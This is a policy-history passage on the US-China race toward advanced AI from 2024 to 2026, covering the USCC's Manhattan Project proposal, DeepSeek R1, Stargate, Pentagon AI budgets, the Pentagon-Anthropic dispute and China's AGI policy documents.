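Katzke and Futerman warned in *The Manhattan Trap* that China might also act before the United States could win. The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* compared building an American superintelligence to building a device during the Cold War that could shoot down every Soviet nuclear missile. The Soviet Union would have had to do something drastic before the device was ready, and China would be in the same position. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that countries would have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters".

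His best reply is that the alternatives are worse. He argued that a close race would create the same temptation to attack and leave no time for safety. He expected a treaty to fail because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He argued that nuclear arms control had survived in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so building a few more in violation of a treaty would have gained little. The deal was meant to give China a better option than attacking.

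The deal's timing is a problem, however, because the United States would offer it only when victory was clear, but China's reasons to attack would grow as that moment approached. China would also have to trust the promises of a country that might soon be able to disarm it. Another critical essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*, faults him for being too pessimistic about international cooperation and for not properly considering a pause.

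Both sides' arguments depend heavily on whether China would race to build AGI without an American project. If it would, an American lead could be the safest outcome available, but otherwise the project might start the race that Aschenbrenner feared.

### The commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the USCC sent Congress its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The trade publication MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) quoted this phrase with "usurp" instead of "surpass".

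They asked for the executive branch to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides funds one year at a time, which makes it hard for a company to plan a data centre around government orders. They also asked for a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority rating, for items that AI developers need. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a project with that status could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of commercial customers.

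The commissioners did not propose a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. In a Reuters report on the release, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong noted that they gave no specific investment strategy.

Congress created the commission in 2000, and the leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. Robin Cleveland was chairman and Reva Price vice-chair. The others were Aaron Friedberg, Kimberly Glas, Carte Goodwin, Jacob Helberg, Michael Kuiken, Leland Miller, Randall Schriver, Cliff Sims, Jonathan Stivers and Michael Wessel. Most had worked in government, in Congress or on trade, and none was an AI researcher. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. All twelve voted for the report, but it ran to hundreds of pages on subjects ranging from Taiwan to unsafe toys, so the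 vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

Kuiken, a former Senate aide, later said he had suggested the idea to his colleagues. Aschenbrenner's essay had appeared five months earlier and could have influenced him, although he did not mention it in that account. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, credits the essay with popularizing an idea that people in Silicon Valley had discussed for years.

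### The evidence about China

Helberg told Reuters on the day of the release that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's published evidence supported the weaker claim that China was investing heavily in AI and making rapid progress. Its analysts described chip subsidies, a network of data centres on which the Chinese government had spent about $6.2 billion, and a new policy called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy.

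The analysts judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Industry insiders interviewed by the New York Times had put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said they were two years behind. The analysts also thought that censorship might hold Chinese models back, because companies had to submit thousands of questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer.

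Journalist Garrison Lovely responded the same day with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter Obsolete. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the recommendations. He wrote that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim. Lovely did not rule out that China was trying to build AGI, but he asked why the report omitted any solid evidence of it.

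He also looked for signs that China's 2017 AI plan was aimed at AGI. The plan's 2030 target for the AI industry's output was close to an ordinary market forecast and far below what a country would expect if it planned to automate most intellectual work. This is a fair reading of the plan, but a document from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT's release.

Lovely also pointed out technical mistakes. The commission's analysts referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI as a model, when it is a company. More seriously, their definition of AGI was inconsistent. A system could be as good as people at everything without surpassing the best of them, so the government would not know when the programme had succeeded. The mistakes suggest that nobody with technical expertise had checked the text closely, though they have little to do with China.

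The commissioners may have seen evidence they could not publish, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. But their defence of the proposal makes it less likely that such evidence was the reason for it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Axios asked Kuiken whether it had increased his sense of urgency. He replied that he had told his colleagues to assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Schriver, by then the vice-chair, said he would be more worried if Americans were complacent while China "surged ahead".

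Kuiken's argument had a precedent in 1949, when the Soviets had already tested their first bomb and American analysts were still predicting that it was years away. But his argument would apply whatever China was doing. If a lack of evidence is a reason to expect a surprise, no intelligence report could show that the programme was unnecessary.

Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. He had told an earlier hearing that if China developed AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

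The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on Lovely's article, cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently met investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu reported that nobody there was running an AGI race and that people expected to let the Americans take the risks, copy the results a few years later and sell them more cheaply. The account was second-hand and based on one traveller's conversations, but Gwern found it telling because Hsu had long argued that China was about to overtake the West in science, so he had little reason to play down its ambitions.

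Gwern mainly asked what the United States would do if it won the race to AGI. If it built AGI a year before China and announced it, he expected China to start its own crash programme, knowing that AGI was possible. The United States could sabotage that programme, bomb it, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth, and Gwern doubted that the advocates of a race had chosen among these options. He thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Aschenbrenner's answer was a deal with China, but the commission had not proposed one.

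### What Congress did

Congress did not establish the programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in early 2025, members of Congress were mainly busy with reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills by a simple majority in the Senate. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. This resembles the Uranium Committee that Roosevelt set up in 1939 more than the Manhattan Project that followed it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

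The commission soon changed its emphasis. In its November 2025 report, it urged Congress to fund a major initiative in quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its warning that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy. On AI, the commissioners wanted to close gaps in the chip controls and proposed a single agency to run export controls, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

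In March 2026 the commission published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), that fits poorly with Helberg's claim. It repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but distinguished it from what Chinese officials call "general AI", meaning broadly capable systems that they want to adapt to particular industries to raise productivity. Luong wrote that China was trying to lead through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than through one breakthrough model. By one estimate, four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion. Luong left open whether China chose this approach or adopted it because export controls left it short of chips.

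## US and allied spending after DeepSeek, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025, two months after the USCC asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Donald Trump returned to the presidency the same day, and his officials have described AI as a race ever since. The Pentagon's headline request for AI rose from $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2025 to $58.5 billion for 2027, but the two totals cover different things, and much of the new money depended on a bill that Congress might never pass.

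### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of a word, which greatly reduces computing. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China with slower communication between them. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

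The engineers turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training favours whatever works. The model wrote several answers to the same problem, and for mathematics a simple program could check which were right. The engineers then subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, it gets about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one and less likely to write answers like the others. Other methods need a second large model to estimate how well the model being trained is doing, so this one used less computing power.

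The engineers trained an early version, R1-Zero, without the usual first step of showing the model worked examples. Its accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition still rose from 16 to 71 percent, and it learned to write longer answers and recheck its steps. The finished R1, which anyone could download, scored 80 percent, about the same as OpenAI's o1, at roughly one twenty-seventh of the price.

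R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company with restricted chips could within months work out a method that OpenAI had kept secret, but much weaker evidence that leading models now cost $6 million. That figure excluded DeepSeek's earlier research, failed experiments, staff and chip purchases. R1 was also not known to be the product of a state programme. The hedge fund High-Flyer had founded and financed DeepSeek.

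A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". He added that cheaper AI could be a good thing. In Washington, supporters and opponents of export controls both cited R1 as evidence for their position. Supporters pointed out that DeepSeek had used chips the government had been too slow to restrict, while opponents thought the chip shortage had taught Chinese engineers to be efficient.

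The clearest legal result was a ban, which costs the government very little. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress prohibited the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. According to the legislative information service Legis1, the act names both DeepSeek and High-Flyer and orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

### Stargate

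On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a venture to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump mentioned China as a competitor and promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity.

None of the $500 billion for Stargate was government money, and the companies had not yet raised most of it. The plans predated both R1 and the new administration, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. DeepSeek therefore cannot have prompted the project, although it gave supporters a new argument for it after 27 January.

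### The AI Action Plan

Two days after the Stargate event, Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI, and he gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The order, like the Stargate event, came before the fall in Nvidia's shares. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance, which it compares to the space race.

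America's AI Action Plan recommended more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and wider use of AI in the armed forces. It also called for the government to test Chinese models for censorship and enforce chip controls more strictly. The plan did not set AGI as a goal and provided no money.

Congress had recently approved new money for military AI, but it did so before the plan existed. The reconciliation law that Trump signed on 4 July, which he called the One Big Beautiful Bill, included about $150 billion for defence. Cushman, in *Pentagon Budget 2026*, counts $15 billion of that for putting low-cost weapons into production, a category that also included some AI. The law provided $145 million for AI to guide one-way attack drones and $250 million for the AI work of Cyber Command, which conducts military operations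 on computer networks.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump assigned the Genesis Mission to the Department of Energy, whose secretary, Chris Wright, had been calling the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project" since the spring. Trump's executive order required the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one system, called the American Science and Security Platform, and to train AI models on them. AI agents would then propose hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories. The department had to list at least 20 scientific problems within 60 days and show the system working on one of them within 270 days. The aim was to double the productivity of American research in a decade.

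The order described a race for technological dominance but named no rival. It also made the work depend on congressional appropriations. The July law had already given the department $150 million for scientific AI models, and much of the rest of the mission consisted of laboratories and computers the department already ran. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had to build its factories from nothing. Genesis also differed from the AGI project the USCC had proposed, because it is mainly a programme for using AI in science.

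Trump's budget requests fit badly with the comparison. For fiscal year 2026 he asked Congress to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds most of the laboratories' basic research, from $8.2 billion to $7.1 billion. He also asked it to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half, to $3.9 billion, while sparing the agency's AI research. Congress refused both cuts and provided about $8.4 billion for the Office of Science and about $8.75 billion for the NSF.

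Congress does not vote on civilian AI research as a separate item, so there is no requested or enacted total to compare with the military one. For fiscal year 2025, President Biden requested $10.2 billion for the NSF as a whole, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion. Lawmakers did not come near the $32 billion for civilian AI research that Schmidt's commission wanted by 2026 in either year.

### A committee on AGI

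*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) is Congress's most direct response to the idea of a foreign AGI programme. Part of the defence act that Trump signed on 18 December, it required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by April 2026 under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, write a policy for adopting such systems and controlling their risks, and plan how people would override them.

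The members also have to assess what adversaries are doing, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI. The word "any" leaves open whether such a programme exists, which is more cautious than Jacob Helberg's statement in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. The act names no adversary. It also doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare, a national security publication, points out, so the members will have to decide what counts as AGI.

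Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the committee will achieve much unless its chairmen take a personal interest. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law did not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the committee's plans and suggested that it look at competition with China.

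### The Pentagon's "AI arms race"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department. It was one of three that day. Together they set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a wartime-speed agenda for AI, data and innovation.

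Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One was a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another was to develop AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning to strikes, and a third was to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project had a single leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. He also wanted suppliers to deliver their newest models to the Pentagon within 30 days of public release. A new board, meeting monthly, could waive any rule not required by law.

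Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a race made dangerous by trading safety for speed. Hegseth was recommending that trade, although he also wrote that the United States was ahead.

Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in the memorandum when telling programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts. He never named China there, referring only to "adversaries", and cited no intelligence about them. He attributed the speed of the race to "commercial AI innovation coming out of America's private sector". He was more forceful in a speech three days later, saying that the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to the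 Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper.

The memorandum added no money. Hegseth planned to use existing programmes, the July 2025 law and the "hundreds of billions" that companies were investing in data centres.

### Military budgets, 2025 to 2027

The Biden administration's Pentagon budget request for fiscal year 2025 included $1.8 billion for AI. According to Defense Tech Insights' *DoD AI investments double* (2025), this was 60 to 70 percent more than the roughly $1.1 billion requested for 2023, well short of the doubling that others had reported. But when the market research company Deltek searched the same request for keywords, it found $20.9 billion in AI-related programmes, barely changed from 2024 and $2.4 billion less than in 2023 (*Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*).

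The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request gave "AI and autonomy" its own budget line for the first time, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Of the $13.4 billion requested, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026) lists only $200 million for AI and automation technologies themselves, with another $1.2 billion for software and for making different systems work together.

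| Fiscal year | Requested by the Pentagon | Provided or proposed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.8 billion for AI | No separate total; a stopgap law funded the Pentagon all year |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy | $225.9 million for the main autonomous warfare office; part of the $15 billion for low-cost weapons in the July 2025 law |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion for AI-related investments; $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare office | Senate committee: an additional $3 billion for that office |

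The $58.5 billion figure, from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cannot include everything that other reports describe as AI spending for 2027. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops drones and the software to coordinate them, alone accounts for $54.6 billion. The Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion for what DefenseScoop calls the "AI Arsenal", a network of secure, government-owned data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog, a military news site, reports a further $4.2 billion line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which received nothing in the previous two years. *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*, from the Indonesian outlet VOI, puts the two computing initiatives at $46 billion together, more than the $33.7 billion total of those two figures.

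DAWG had taken over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. It had received $225.9 million in 2026, so the request was for about 240 times as much. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill, as did all of the $4.2 billion for sovereign infrastructure.

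Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put one-time increases and fast-changing technology in the reconciliation request because it would have more time to spend the funds. MeriTalk called the plan a major gamble and quoted Hurst as replying that the department wouldn't ask for money it didn't want.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the 2025 law almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee wrote that priorities needed steady annual funding and that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough. It moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, but most of this was for munitions, aircraft and missile defence. Its *Defense, 2027* shows an additional $3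 billion for DAWG, about 6 percent of what the Pentagon had wanted from reconciliation.

On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released texts of the defence authorisation act for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described its text as negotiated, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two versions still differed. Both versions would authorise, but not appropriate, $1.141 trillion, mostly for purposes other than AI. The research provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include a pilot programme to protect the data that AI systems use and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones.

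Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, according to the USCC's staff paper. At that rate, they would match the Pentagon's whole AI request for fiscal year 2025 in two days and its 2027 request in two months. Amazon alone expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026. The US government had paid for most of the country's AI research in the 1960s, but by 2026 the Pentagon was mainly a customer for AI developed by companies.

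### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration's decision to allow the sale of better chips to China suggests that staying ahead of China was not its only concern. It first tightened the rules, requiring a licence in April 2025 to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 restrictions. It reversed that decision in July, nine days before the Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

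In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent share. Ten days later he signed the act that banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon. Congress had left out a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for H200 exports, including independent testing and a limit on volume relative to American sales.

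US officials argued that selling Nvidia chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, of customers. That strategy could make sense in a long commercial contest, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months in AGI could decide the balance of power, because Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for permission to sell the chips, and the US government gained revenue from the sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying one of the chips, the H20, so the exports may have helped China less than critics feared.

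### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In his memorandum, Hegseth then told officials to avoid models whose makers restricted lawful military uses, and to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

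*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the confrontation that followed in February. The law at issue, the Defense Production Act, lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. Instead of invoking it, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

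The consequences reached other companies in mid-July, when the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. According to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), some of the resistance came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks and to test whether it could break into foreign ones. A former senior official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

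A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon was thus prepared to lose a leading supplier in order to control how it used AI, while the NSA kept the same supplier because of foreign rivals. In June, Trump had ordered security agencies to update their procurement so they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies. Pentagon officials say that the dispute has not slowed them down and that they integrated a new Google model within four days of its release.

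The dispute may also have made government-owned computers more attractive, but it does not explain the request for them. The Pentagon would still need models to run on those computers, and private companies make the best ones.

### "What about China?"

By August 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow AI development. The New York Times reported that people inside the administration responded by asking, "What about China?" They believed the United States led by about six months and feared losing that lead. Outside experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, though probably years behind in making advanced chips.

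Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could pause for safety, but officials now treated the lead as a reason not to pause. Six months is also much shorter than the two-year lead he had in mind.

In late August Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a similar warning at an event held by the news site Breitbart. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported it in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), under a headline that China could overtake the United States. But the report quotes him only as saying that if the United States did not lead in AI, its military and economic superiority would be at risk. In May, when Michael was a witness at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing, the chair opened by listing China "rapidly closing the gap in artificial intelligence"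 among the threats that senators had already heard about.

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Musk, supported slower development. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, replied that this was a race the United States could not lose. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports his remarks to Politico and adds that Trump shared the Pentagon's view and expected people to keep control of advanced AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a runaway AI system could harm the Pentagon as it could any other organisation.

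The administration made some concessions to safety. In August it told the largest developers that the government would review new models for their ability to make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempted open models (those anyone can download and modify), including many Chinese ones. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for all AI. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

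The accord does not require anyone to slow down, so it is compatible with a race. Some in Congress wanted to do more to help companies cooperate. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports that senators tried to exempt AI from some competition law and says the debate over safety gave the attempt new significance.

### China and the other causes

China was prominent in speeches but much less so in the decision documents. Hegseth's memorandum and the Genesis order do not mention it. The senators who wrote the 2027 spending bill named China alongside Russia, Iran and North Korea, but they were explaining the whole defence budget. *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official, when asked about the AI Arsenal, justified it by citing the White House's Action Plan. Officials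 could therefore justify new spending with an earlier American policy document, without producing a report on what China was building.

Stargate and the order for an Action Plan came before officials reacted to R1, and the Pentagon's largest request came 15 months afterwards, so the timing does not suggest that DeepSeek prompted them. DeepSeek may have made Congress more willing to spend, but only the ban can be traced directly to it.

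The new money Congress had approved was mostly for weapons. The war in Ukraine had shown how effective large numbers of cheap drones could be, which was a strong reason to buy them regardless of Chinese progress in AI. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in 2023, she cited China, but her concern was its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Trump also wanted to raise the whole defense budget by 42 percent, to $1.5 trillion, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports. AI would have received more in such a budget even if China had made no progress in the field.

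AI companies' promises were another cause of the spending. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capitalists and AI companies attract money and political attention with predictions too vague and distant to check. This may explain some enthusiasm for AGI, but it doesn't fully account for how useful the models had become by 2026, when the NSA was fighting to keep one.

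China therefore looks like a secondary cause of the military requests. It probably made them larger and helped officials resist calls for caution. It did not trigger Stargate, and there is little evidence that a specific report about Chinese AGI research led to any appropriation.

### Europe and South Korea

American allies had to catch up with both the United States and China. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement. She said global leadership was "still up for grabs", so she disagreed with the view she often heard that Europe was late to the race and the United States and China had got ahead.

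InvestAI was supposed to raise €200 billion, with €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion to come from public funds. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European researchers and companies could train large models. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programmes, so little of the €200 billion was clearly new public money.

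Stargate probably affected the size and timing of the announcement. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France and called it the country's equivalent of Stargate. But the Commission had started opening its supercomputers to AI companies in 2024, and European leaders had worried about falling behind American technology firms since the time of ESPRIT. Their main motive was again commercial, though they also increasingly wanted to depend less on American suppliers. DeepSeek encouraged them because it suggested that a latecomer with fewer chips could compete.

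In early 2025 South Korea's government decided to acquire 10,000 advanced AI chips, and in May the National Assembly approved about 1.5 trillion won for them in a supplementary budget. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June, promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice meant third behind the United States and China. He requested 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025.

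Lee told the National Assembly that a country that fell a day behind in AI would fall a generation behind. He was speaking mainly about industry, and he had other reasons to spend, since South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need and the economy was growing slowly. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, Park Geun-hye had promised a tenth as much, spread over almost five years.

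## What is known about China's pursuit of AGI, 2023–2026

When American officials answer calls for caution with "What about China?", they assume that China would keep moving towards AGI if the United States slowed down. The USCC offered little evidence for this assumption in 2024, but more has come out since. The newer evidence covers what Chinese leaders write, what the state funds, what the armed forces buy and what companies say they are building. A careful threat report would treat these separately, because a founder's ambition to build AGI doesn't show that the government has a programme to build it.

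### The Chinese term for AGI

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Communist Party's Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The wording therefore leaves unclear whether China's leaders had adopted OpenAI's goal of building AGI or were only responding to the arrival of chatbots.

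*An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, presents a debate on China's pursuit of AGI between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer points out that everyone in the field was discussing AGI that spring. The Skeptic replies that party newspapers usually explain major announcements, and that a People's Daily article a couple of months later contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described it as still in its early stages. The People's Daily article supports the more modest reading of the Politburo's words, because it was written to tell Chinese officials what the Politburo meant.

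Later statements have mostly been about applications. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its AI Plus policy that aim for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The newsletter High Capacity found no direct reference to AGI in the policy, and notes that Xi Jinping did not mention AGI at a Politburo study session on AI in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

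Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four proposals to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on openness, security, cultural exchange and global governance, none of which concerned AGI. He wanted AI to be "always under human control", and he valued China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. The government's 2017 plan set 1 trillion yuan as the core AI industry's 2030 target, so Chinese companies reached it four years early if the two categories match.

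The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted on 12 March 2026, goes a little further. One sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and ends with a call to "explore" ways of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant said that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. Another answered that a five-year plan carries more weight, because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. The sentence gives no deadline, budget or definition, and the phrase takes up less than half of it in a plan of about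 140 pages.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan gives far more attention to AI as a whole than to AGI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also found the plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. The plan aims to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China also pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. These passages show that China's leaders see themselves in a contest over technology, but the passages apply to chips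 and quantum computers as much as to AGI.

### What the state funds

The largest announcement came in January 2025, when the state-controlled Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years to support AI. Its chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", and every major economic ministry sent a representative to the launch. The total includes loans, bonds and leasing, so companies will have to pay much of it back, and it covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft as well as AI models. Ge named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority, and these would also help anyone building AGI.

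Programmes closer to AGI have been much smaller. The AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million on dozens of research projects. After the Politburo's statement, the industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, which emphasised health care, city management and self-driving cars.

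It is unclear how much of the announced money has reached recipients. The $300 million is the only state figure in ChinaTalk's debate that describes spending. The Bank of China has only pledged its trillion yuan, and a state-backed chip fund that raised $47.5 billion in 2024 will invest it over several years. Many earlier state funds fell far short of their targets. Reported bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in the same DigiChina collection, but that total covers every kind of technology.

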